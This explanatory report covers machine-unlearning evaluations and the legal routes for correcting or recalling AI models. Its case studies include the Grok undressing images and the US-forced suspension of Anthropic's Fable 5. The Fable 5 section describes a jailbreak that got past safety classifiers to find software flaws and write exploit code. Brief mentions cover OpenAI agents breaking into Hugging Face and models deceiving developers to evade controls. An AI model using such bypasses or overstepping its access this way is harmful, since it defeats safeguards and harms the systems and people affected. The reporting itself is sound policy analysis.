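TOFU uses invented authors so that researchers can control which facts a model has learned about them. They fine-tune the model on these facts and, with little compute, can fine-tune a second copy without some of the facts for comparison. But a fact learned in a short round of fine-tuning may be easier to remove than one that appeared in thousands of documents during pre-training.

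Without a retrained model for comparison, a low score can mislead. A model that refuses every question about an author gives no right answers, so it appears to have forgotten perfectly. A retrained model would attempt an answer and sometimes get part of it right. Yoon and colleagues point out that several later papers use TOFU without its retrained model and check only whether the model has stopped giving the right answer.

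Dorna and colleagues evaluated 12 measures used to test unlearning. They trained 30 models on the TOFU facts and 30 on similar data without those facts, then checked how well each measure could tell the two groups apart. One common measure, ROUGE, counts how much of the wording in a model's answer matches a reference answer. It scored 0.79, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. They also ranked eight unlearning methods. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, came first, though they warn that their way of ranking has limitations.

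### How often the knowledge comes back

Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 have mostly found that knowledge a model seems to have lost can return after further training. Xu and colleagues applied six unlearning methods to Yi-6B, an open-weight language model. Its accuracy on the forget set, the data it was meant to forget, was 78.9% at the start. A version of gradient ascent with a retain loss lowered this to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings, but brief further training raised it back to about 77%.

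Some of that recovery is unsurprising, because the further training included the forgotten material and even a model that had never seen it would have learned something. Dorna and colleagues allowed for this by comparing unlearned models with one that had never learned the facts. Many of the unlearned models learned them faster, which suggests that they had kept part of the knowledge. ROUGE scored only 0.48 on this test of whether apparently successful unlearning holds up.

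Compression, or quantisation, can have a similar effect by accident. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains that methods designed to protect a model's other abilities change its weights only slightly. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.300 to 0.304, and compression then rounds every weight to the nearest tenth. The weight becomes 0.3, just as it would have without unlearning. In tests on Llama-2-7B, compression to 8 bits per weight mostly preserved the results of unlearning, while 4 bits, which allows only 16 possible values, did the most damage. The forgetting produced by plain gradient ascent survived even at 4 bits, but that method had badly damaged the model's general usefulness.

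Newer unlearning methods are usually less affected by compression. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports MUSE scores for one method before and after compression to 4 bits. Lower scores mean the model retains less of the material targeted for removal.

| What the test measures | Before compression | After compression |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating news articles | 1.10 | 5.79 |
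| Knowing what the articles say | 19.37 | 28.80 |
| Repeating books | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Knowing what the books say | 30.90 | 25.48 |

The method therefore worked for books but less well for news. *KUDA* (2026), which alters a model's internal representations, found no consistent return of knowledge after compression to 8 or 4 bits, including on WMDP, although 4-bit compression made the model somewhat less useful. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, also report more durable forgetting on MUSE and TOFU when they change only the layers that matter most for forgetting. Researchers may well solve the compression problem, but forgetting that survives compression may not survive further training, which Xu and colleagues found to be the more reliable way to expose remaining knowledge.

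They sort the outcomes by whether the forgetting lasts and whether it harms the rest of the model. They found only one apparent case of forgetting that was both lasting and harmless. Repeated requests made the results worse, and when they applied up to 100 deletions in sequence, some methods ruined the model's performance on everything, sometimes permanently. This is a serious limitation for a developer in Zou's position, because people withdraw at different times.

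Unlearning also works poorly on *poisoned* data, which somebody has planted to change a model's behaviour. Yoon and colleagues cite tests in which existing methods often failed to remove the effect of the poison even when the researchers knew every poisoned example. The task is harder if the developer has found only some of the bad examples. Triantafillou and colleagues describe research in which methods built to remove known examples failed badly in that situation.

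### Removing data does not prevent an output

Even perfect unlearning might not give people what they want. Bogen and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, argue that "unlearning" covers two aims: removing the influence of data from a model and suppressing certain outputs. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, makes the same distinction. A method that achieves one aim may not help with the other.

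If a law requires a company to remove someone's data, blocking certain answers may not be enough, whatever users see.

A model may still give an unwanted answer after its developer removes the relevant training data. It can produce a particular phone number that was never in its data, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on openly licensed pictures, but it can draw something very like Mickey Mouse because some of those pictures were personal photographs that included him. A model retrained without a patient's records might still infer that person's illness from the records of similar patients, if a user supplied enough details.

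Deciding what to remove is also hard. Deleting the official pictures of Spiderman leaves photographs of people in Spiderman costumes, but deleting everything to do with spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue would make the model much worse at other things. Dangerous knowledge is also hard to separate from harmless knowledge, since much of it builds on ordinary school chemistry. Filters avoid the need to choose which data to delete, but a filter that blocks Spiderman needs information about what he looks like, so the company keeps in one part of its system what it removed from another.

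Bogen and colleagues concluded that judges and regulators should ask whether a developer took reasonable steps rather than expect a perfect result. They also doubted that the methods would improve much soon. The newer work on compression is progress, but it mostly makes suppression more durable and doesn't show that the resulting models match retrained ones.

One reply is that suppression is often enough. A person whose home address appears in a chatbot's answers mainly wants strangers to stop seeing it. Yoon and colleagues accept suppression as a goal but want developers to call it that and test it as such. Suppression falls short when the data taught the model something more general. They imagine a company that trains a model on another developer's worked mathematical solutions without permission. Blocking those solutions would still leave the company with a model that is better at mathematics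 in general, the benefit it was not entitled to.

Another objection is that retraining a leading model costs too much to serve as a standard. Yoon and colleagues answer that the cost doesn't change what a claim of unlearning means. A developer can compare its model with a cheaper substitute, such as a small retrained model or a version saved before the disputed data was added, as long as it discloses that it did so.

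A retrained model may invent an answer, or give the right one because it learned the fact from other data. Retraining can therefore also look like the wrong standard, but Yoon and colleagues reply that both outcomes are what removing the data means. If people want the model to stay silent, the developer needs a separate rule about outputs.

Triantafillou and colleagues try to define formally what it means to remove a concept from a model. They use "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples and "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. The standard for unlearning is a model retrained without any example of the concept, even though the developer may have only a few examples to work from. This gives researchers a clear target for removing something like an artistic style. But Triantafillou and colleagues admit that nobody may be able to list every example in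 practice, and that some abilities come from so many kinds of data that the definition doesn't apply, so it is still difficult to decide what to remove.

### Which faults still need retraining

Unlearning works best when a developer can identify exactly which data to remove and planned for deletion before training. In large language models, it mostly makes certain answers less likely.

| Fault | What unlearning can do today | What needs retraining |
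|---|---|---|
| People withdraw their records from a small, specialised model | Remove their influence exactly, if the developer used shards | The affected shards, or the whole model if there are none |
| A language model repeats a private or copyrighted passage | Make repetition less likely, alongside a filter | The model, if the passage's influence has to go |
| A model gives dangerous technical help | Add one layer of protection to a hosted model; open weights are less secure because anyone can train them further | Possibly the model, but it may still work out some of what the developer removed |
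| A model gained a general skill from data its developer had no right to use | Hide the original examples, but not reliably remove the skill | Everything trained since the data came in |
| Someone poisoned or mislabelled part of the data | Sometimes reduce the effect, if the developer knows all the bad examples | The model, after the developer has cleaned the data |

A developer can sometimes retrain a model without starting again. If the faulty data came in during fine-tuning, the developer can return to the weights it saved beforehand and repeat only that stage, much as SISA does with its slices. This takes far less computation than repeating pre-training, but it works only if the developer kept those weights and a record of which data it used when.

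If the data was used in pre-training, a developer can block the worst outputs at once and leave the data out of its next model. The people concerned must wait for that model, and the old one remains influenced by their data for as long as anyone runs it. Whether a regulator would accept that delay, or blocked outputs in place of removal, depends on the law and the order in question.

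## Who can require a model to be corrected or withdrawn?

A law can require a developer to deal with a faulty model without being told to, require it to report the fault, or let an authority order a remedy. The European Union's AI Act contains all three kinds of rule, though as of December 2026 the main duty to act without being told to would not apply for another year. The leading state laws in the US require reports but do not give anyone the power to recall a model, which helps explain why Florida and a group of nonprofits have asked judges to halt AI development instead.

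### What providers in the EU must do unprompted

Article 20 of the AI Act covers providers of *high-risk* systems, which are either systems for uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants, or AI in certain regulated products, such as toys and medical devices. A provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate", according to *Article 20*, a page on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website. The provider chooses the remedy and must act without waiting for an order. It must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers and importers. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

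The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Many older systems will be exempt even after the high-risk rules start. Under the European Union's amended text, a high-risk system already on the market by then has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. If the provider has lawfully sold even one unit by then, it can keep selling identical ones. Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. The exemption could discourage thorough repairs, because a provider that substantially redesigns an old system to fix a fault would have to meet all the high-risk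 rules, while one that makes a small patch would not.

Article 73 requires a provider to report a *serious incident* to the national authority. Serious incidents include a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and a breach of fundamental rights law. The provider usually has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but only 10 for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to *CHAPTER IX*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of that part of the Act. Those measures are set out in the 2019 regulation on product checks, which requires authorities to have a seriously dangerous product withdrawn or recalled if nothing else will remove the danger.

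Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but only to high-risk systems. The article that defines those systems does not apply until December 2027, so providers presumably have little to report before then.

### What European authorities can order

National authorities work under Article 79. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 79* summarises the procedure:

1. An authority that suspects a system presents a risk evaluates whether it complies with the Act, paying particular attention to vulnerable groups.
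2. If the system doesn't comply, the authority requires the company to correct, withdraw or recall it.
3. If the problem extends beyond the country's borders, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states.
4. If the company does too little, the authority itself restricts or bans the system provisionally and notifies the others.

The company has at most 15 working days for the second step, or fewer if a law on that product sets a shorter limit, according to the text at ai-act-law.eu. Other countries and the Commission then normally have three months to object to a provisional ban, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice that the Act prohibits. If nobody objects, the ban counts as justified and the other countries must take similar measures.

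The procedure covers high-risk systems, prohibited systems, and systems that both break the Act's transparency rules and present a risk, according to a recital reproduced by Springlex. Authorities can already act against these systems, such as a program that infers employees' emotions at work, which the Act has banned since February 2025.

National authorities no longer oversee the best-known chatbots. Since the amendments, the AI Office, a part of the Commission, has sole responsibility for most systems made by the same company or group as the general-purpose model they run on. It is also responsible for AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office therefore oversees ChatGPT, while the national authority still oversees a travel company's chatbot that runs on one of OpenAI's models. Exceptions include systems for the police and the courts, and AI in regulated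 products.

The AI Office can order a system withdrawn or recalled after notifying the authority in each country concerned. It can also inspect a company's premises and demand access to the system. It must send the company its preliminary findings before it formally finds a breach. It can also end a case by making the company's promises binding. A company that ignores an order can face penalty payments of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

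This arrangement avoids 27 different decisions about ChatGPT, but it may be slower. A national authority that suspects a breach can only ask the AI Office to look into it, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

Article 93 deals with general-purpose models themselves, such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 or Mistral Large 3, in the examples given by the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026). AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* lists what the Commission may "request" from a provider:

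- steps to comply with the basic duties of all such providers, for example on documentation and copyright;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an official evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a *systemic risk*, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models;
- a restriction on supplying the model, or its withdrawal or recall.

A provider that refuses the Commission's request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provision for these fines began to apply on 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as the most extreme use of the Commission's power. The Commission would probably start with a "structured dialogue", which Article 93 allows but does not require, and might accept binding promises instead.

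The Act defines "recall" only for AI systems, so it's unclear what the Commission could expect beyond a closed download page and a warning if it asked for an open-weight model to be recalled.

| Rule | What it does | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk report serious incidents to the AI Office | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents | 2 August 2026, with little effect before December 2027 |
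| Article 79 | National authorities order correction, withdrawal or recall | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 75 to 75d | The AI Office does the same for systems under its control | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 93 | The Commission requests measures for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 5, new clauses | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
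| Article 20 | Providers of high-risk systems correct, withdraw, disable or recall them unprompted | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

As of early December 2026, there was no publicly known case of the Commission or a national authority using these powers to withdraw or recall a model.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act requires providers of the most capable models to report incidents "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, does set deadlines. A company that signs its safety chapter commits to filing a first report within two days of learning that its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious security breach, such as theft of the weights, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

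The code also comes close to imposing a duty to withdraw. Signatories decide in advance which levels of systemic risk they will accept. If a model exceeds them, the company must respond as necessary by holding back, restricting, withdrawing or recalling it. This partly fills the gap left by Article 20, which does not cover general-purpose models as such. But by setting its own levels, each company largely decides when the duty arises.

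OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The July 2026 amendments describe such codes as having "limited legal effect". A company that follows the code isn't legally presumed to comply with the Act, but it can use its adherence as evidence. Meta has the same duties under the Act as the other companies and has to show in some other way that it meets them.

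### American laws that require reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets the attorney general seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation but gives no official the power to order a model off the market. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include injuries or deaths after somebody steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. The largest developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

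New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that removed that clause. The final law fits the description in Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, which mentions only safety and transparency requirements.

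A developer could report a dangerous fault on time, leave the model online and break neither law's reporting rule. Reports can still lead to a correction, because a company that has to explain an incident to the state has a reason to fix the problem first.

No federal statute creates a general power to recall AI models. The FTC can seek a model's deletion under consumer protection law, and other agencies can recall cars and medical devices that contain AI. The government also used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable 5 offline. An executive order from December 2025 calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, so the current administration seems unlikely to propose a recall power.

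### Asking a court for a halt

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, after prosecutors read the ChatGPT conversations of the man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs brought the case under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back to state court.

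On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), the order would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party. OpenAI would also have to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, collecting young children's data without notice, overstating ChatGPT's safety, presenting it as having human qualities it doesn't have, and letting it prolong conversations to keep users engaged.

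Only the order on minors would withdraw anything from existing users. The first order concerns models that don't exist yet, and the last would require a correction to the product. The state's main evidence for the first order is what OpenAI and its leaders have admitted, including the company's account of how its agents broke into Hugging Face. In the motion, the state says the defendants asked the government to "tie them to the mast", and it offers to do so.

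The court may be unable to grant the order in a useful form. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI*, the law cited in the motion allows injunctions that are "effective throughout the state". A judge could fairly easily apply such an injunction to ChatGPT accounts in Florida, but OpenAI trains its models elsewhere. The company responded that it had already paused training of its most capable models and that rules should cover the whole industry. It resumed training three days after the motion. The judge had still not ruled in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

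Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. A court would find that condition hard to apply, since researchers have no agreed test for alignment.

The broadest request came on 12 November, when Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI, all nonprofits, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that they want each company immediately banned from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court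 stop business practices that are unlawful under another rule. The practices they call unlawful include using AI to improve AI and developing superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

The nonprofit plaintiffs have some support in California law, under which a company that developed an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. But no statute prohibits building a more capable model, so they have to rely on broader rules, such as those against public nuisance and unauthorised access to computers. Those rules fit incidents that have already happened, such as the attack on Hugging Face, better than models that haven't been built.

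The nonprofits also have to show that they have a right to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under this law only if they lost money or property because of the practice. California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it had to divert resources to respond to the practice. The nonprofits may be able to argue that they did, but they would need to show more than the ordinary cost of campaigning or bringing the lawsuit.

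Even if the case succeeded completely, all current models would stay online with any faults they have. The order could also obstruct repairs, because developers often fix a model by releasing a better one, and someone would have to decide whether a version that makes fewer mistakes counts as "more capable". When Bot Mutiny reported on the case the day after it began, no court had ruled on the request and no company had filed a response.

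### China's duty to correct

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require providers to correct the model as well as its output. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it and remove it. The provider must also address the cause, for example by training the model further, and report to the authorities. If a user is breaking the law with the service, the provider must warn the user or restrict or end their access, and keep records.

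An earlier draft gave providers three months to retrain a model to stop it producing the same content again. The final version dropped this deadline, perhaps because retraining can't guarantee that result. If no other law sets a penalty, the authorities can issue a warning and order a correction by a certain date. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. They can also have Chinese network operators block access to services from abroad that break the rules.

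The measures apply to services offered to the public in China, not to models that a company or university only develops or uses internally. "Illegal content" also includes political speech that the government prohibits, so a company must fix a model that generates criticism of the state, as well as one that helps fraudsters.

### Data protection suspensions

Data protection authorities acted against chatbots well before the AI Act's main enforcement powers began to apply in August 2026. Their orders are the closest precedents for those powers.

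| Case | Legal ground | Remedy | Terms of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and ChatGPT, March 2023 | No proper notice to people whose data OpenAI used, no clear legal basis for training on it, false statements about people, no age check | A temporary ban on processing the data of people in Italy | Notices, ways to object and to have false data corrected or erased, and an age check |
| Italy and DeepSeek, January 2025 | Inadequate answers about what data the company collected and where it kept it | An immediate limit on processing Italian users' data | No agreed list comparable to OpenAI's |
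| South Korea and DeepSeek, February 2025 | Poor information about data use, and transfers to other companies without consent | DeepSeek removed its app from Korean app stores on the regulator's advice | A privacy policy in Korean, an end to the disputed transfers, and a way to refuse use of one's prompts for training |

The Italian authority, the Garante, banned OpenAI from processing personal data. It did not order a shutdown, but OpenAI could not comply while Italians were using ChatGPT, so it blocked the service in Italy. Two weeks later the Garante published a list of conditions, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April 2023, after about four weeks. OpenAI did not have to retrain its model. The Garante accepted that the company might be unable to correct a false statement about someone, in which case it had to offer erasure.

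The negotiation worked because OpenAI wanted its Italian users back. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante issued its order two days after announcing its questions. By then DeepSeek's app had disappeared from the Italian app stores.

South Korea's regulator made more progress with DeepSeek, which admitted that it had given too little attention to Korean law and agreed to suspend new downloads from 15 February. Existing users kept the app, and the website still worked, so the regulator could only advise them not to type in personal information. The regulator later found that DeepSeek had been sending what users typed to a company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and told DeepSeek to have those texts destroyed. Downloads resumed on 28 April.

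These orders dealt with how a company ran a service and did not affect DeepSeek's published weights. Anyone in Rome or Seoul could still download the DeepSeek-R1 model or use it through another provider. This did not undermine the orders' purpose, because a copy on someone's own computer sends no data to DeepSeek.

### The Grok images

In the last days of 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X discovered that Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, would alter photographs to undress the people in them. Anyone could reply to a posted picture and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini, and the result appeared in public. Most of the victims were women, and some were children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to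 show children.

On 9 January 2026, X took its first measure, limiting Grok's image tools on the site to paying subscribers. Subscribers could still make such images, though their payment details made them easier to identify, and the separate Grok app and website remained open to everyone. A Commission spokesman objected that the Commission did not want to see such images at all, whether or not users paid. The Commission had already ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year.

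Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, on 10 and 11 January respectively. Malaysia's communications regulator had sent X and xAI two notices that month. It concluded from the replies that the companies relied mainly on users to report abuse, which helps only after an image exists. The blocks were quick, but they also stopped harmless uses of Grok, and people could get around them with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location.

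On 14 January X went further and announced that Grok on X would no longer edit photographs to show real people in revealing clothing, even for paying users. Only subscribers would continue to be able to create images with Grok on X. X also said it would block users from generating images of real people in underwear or similar clothing in countries where this was illegal.

This was the kind of correction the Commission had wanted, but it had gaps. The announcement mainly covered Grok within X, and journalists found that the separate app would still undress people. The country blocks also depended on local law and on knowing the user's location. In tests that Reuters published in early February, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of reporters' 55 requests, even though the reporters had often told it that the person had not consented. The test was small, and the reporters used pictures of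 themselves and one another, but a working safeguard should have blocked nearly all the requests.

The countries that had blocked Grok restored it anyway. Malaysia did so on 23 January, after X confirmed that it had introduced safeguards. Indonesia followed on 1 February, after X made written commitments, and warned that it would block Grok again if the abuse continued. Both relied on the company's assurances, much as Italy had with OpenAI. The Reuters tests suggest that an independent check would have been worthwhile.

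On 26 January the Commission opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to determine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's features. At that time the AI Act did not specifically ban this use.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned the supply of AI systems meant to make child abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a general image tool if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent them and "to correct observed or reported misuse". A provider that learns of a way around its filter and does nothing may therefore be supplying a prohibited product.

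If Grok's safeguards failed in the same way now, the AI Office would handle the case, because Grok is part of a very large online platform. It could order X to fix or withdraw the tool, and it could also act on the separate app, because xAI built that app on its own model. The duty to take corrective measures is weaker for downloadable image generators. According to the regulation's recitals, these measures have to be reasonable given how the developer released the system, for example as open source.

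## What happened when the US government forced a frontier model offline?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to switch off its two newest models three days after their release. It used export rules, which normally restrict what American companies send abroad. The shutdown was a suspension, though Anthropic called it a recall, and access returned in less than three weeks. It took effect everywhere at once because both models were hosted, so users had no copies of their own to keep running.

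Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was for the public, so Anthropic added safety classifiers that block requests resembling preparation for an attack.

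| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have got past Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
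| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

### One day from the report to the shutdown

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that Amazon called officials on Thursday evening, and that at least five other companies contacted the administration that night or the next morning. Officials then spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain.

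A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

Lutnick had barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access without a licence, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He had not ordered a complete shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A company can guess what country a user is in from their internet connection, but not their citizenship. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone and left its older ones running.

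Such speed would have been valuable if attackers had been about to use the bypass. But Anthropic had already worked with the US government and others for weeks before the launch to test the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had also given officials the release date several times and that they had not objected.

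### How serious was the bypass?

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. A *universal* jailbreak gets a model to produce a wide range of forbidden behaviour, while a narrow one works for a particular kind of request. Much of the dispute was about which kind Amazon had found and what an attacker could gain from it.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, publicly made the government's case, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in the Lawfare article *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. According to Sacks, a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or pull the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when it refused. Another person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness",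 and that none of this would have happened if it had moved to fix the fault or pause access.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. It said Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic described the flaws it had seen as minor and already known. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had itself found and reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order.

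Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. It says many of them, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing they couldn't have got from a weaker model.

That comparison came from the company with the most to gain from it. It shows that other models could produce the outputs Amazon had obtained, but not how much further someone could have pushed the technique. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats because they fell short of Mythos's level. On that view, a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards matters more than the same weakness elsewhere, because those safeguards restrict a more dangerous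 model. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, is an independent expert, though she read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. In her view, the researchers had asked the kind of questions a system's defenders would ask, and every AI model needed to be able to answer them.

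*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treated the jailbreak's severity as unresolved two weeks after the order. It also gives a reason not to be surprised that a jailbreak was found. Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days. The same institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of testing in April. Few models would remain available if any jailbreak were enough to force a model offline.

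The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March, after the company sought limits on military uses of its models, and some critics saw the order as further punishment, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, couldn't tell whether the motive was punishment or extreme caution about national security, and called the order "cartoonish" either way. The security researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought it on itself by describing its product as a munition "in every press release". No public evidence establishes the motive, but officials also held back an OpenAI model two weeks later, which suggests they weren't only trying to punish Anthropic.

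### How an export rule reached a chatbot

The main parts of American export law relevant here are the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. They cover civilian goods and technology that could also have military uses. Unlike the powers in the previous section, American export law was not written with faulty AI products in mind.

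The government's basic tool is a *licence requirement*, which means a company must apply for permission before it exports a controlled item, and the government can refuse. Lutnick demanded an individual licence application "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. He did not say why the restriction was necessary.

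BIS normally creates a licence requirement by publishing a rule, often after inviting comments. With an *"is informed" letter*, BIS instead tells one company privately that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction, and the requirement applies immediately. The department had often used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that they usually concern specific customers. No earlier letter had covered every foreign national in the world.

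The *deemed-export rule* extended the order to people inside the United States. If an American company releases controlled technology to a Brazilian engineer in Texas, the law treats this as an export to Brazil. The rule doesn't apply to citizens or permanent residents, but it does apply to people on temporary work visas, and AI companies employ many of them.

Together, these rules gave the Commerce Department something close to a recall power for a hosted model. The department could reach every user through one company, without a hearing or a finding that the product was defective. The same letter would have much less effect on an open-weight model. The export regulations also make an exception for widely disseminated software, which fits published weights better than a hosted service.

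### Is answering a foreign user an export?

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, found the government's legal basis plausible on its face. He considered three things the government might be controlling.

It is easiest to argue that the model's *weights* are controlled technology. But users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so controlling them would affect only employees with access to the files. It might even deny access to some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

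The model's *answers* could count as exports too. The regulations define technology as information "necessary" for developing or using controlled items, which include equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer that helps a foreign reader build such software is arguably an export.

*Access* to the running model is the hardest to fit under export controls, which have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not go that far. Rozenshtein wrote that the government would have to justify blocking all access by arguing that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers. The legal question would then depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

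He wrote this the day before Bloomberg published the letter. With the text in hand, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the journal's blog, was more doubtful. Its main argument concerns the word "release":

1. Under the deemed-export rule, a company has to release technology or source code to a foreign person.
2. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.
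3. A Fable 5 user sends a question and receives an answer, without ever seeing the weights, the design or the code.
4. Using the model is therefore probably not a release, and the department had no authority to bar foreigners in the United States from using it.

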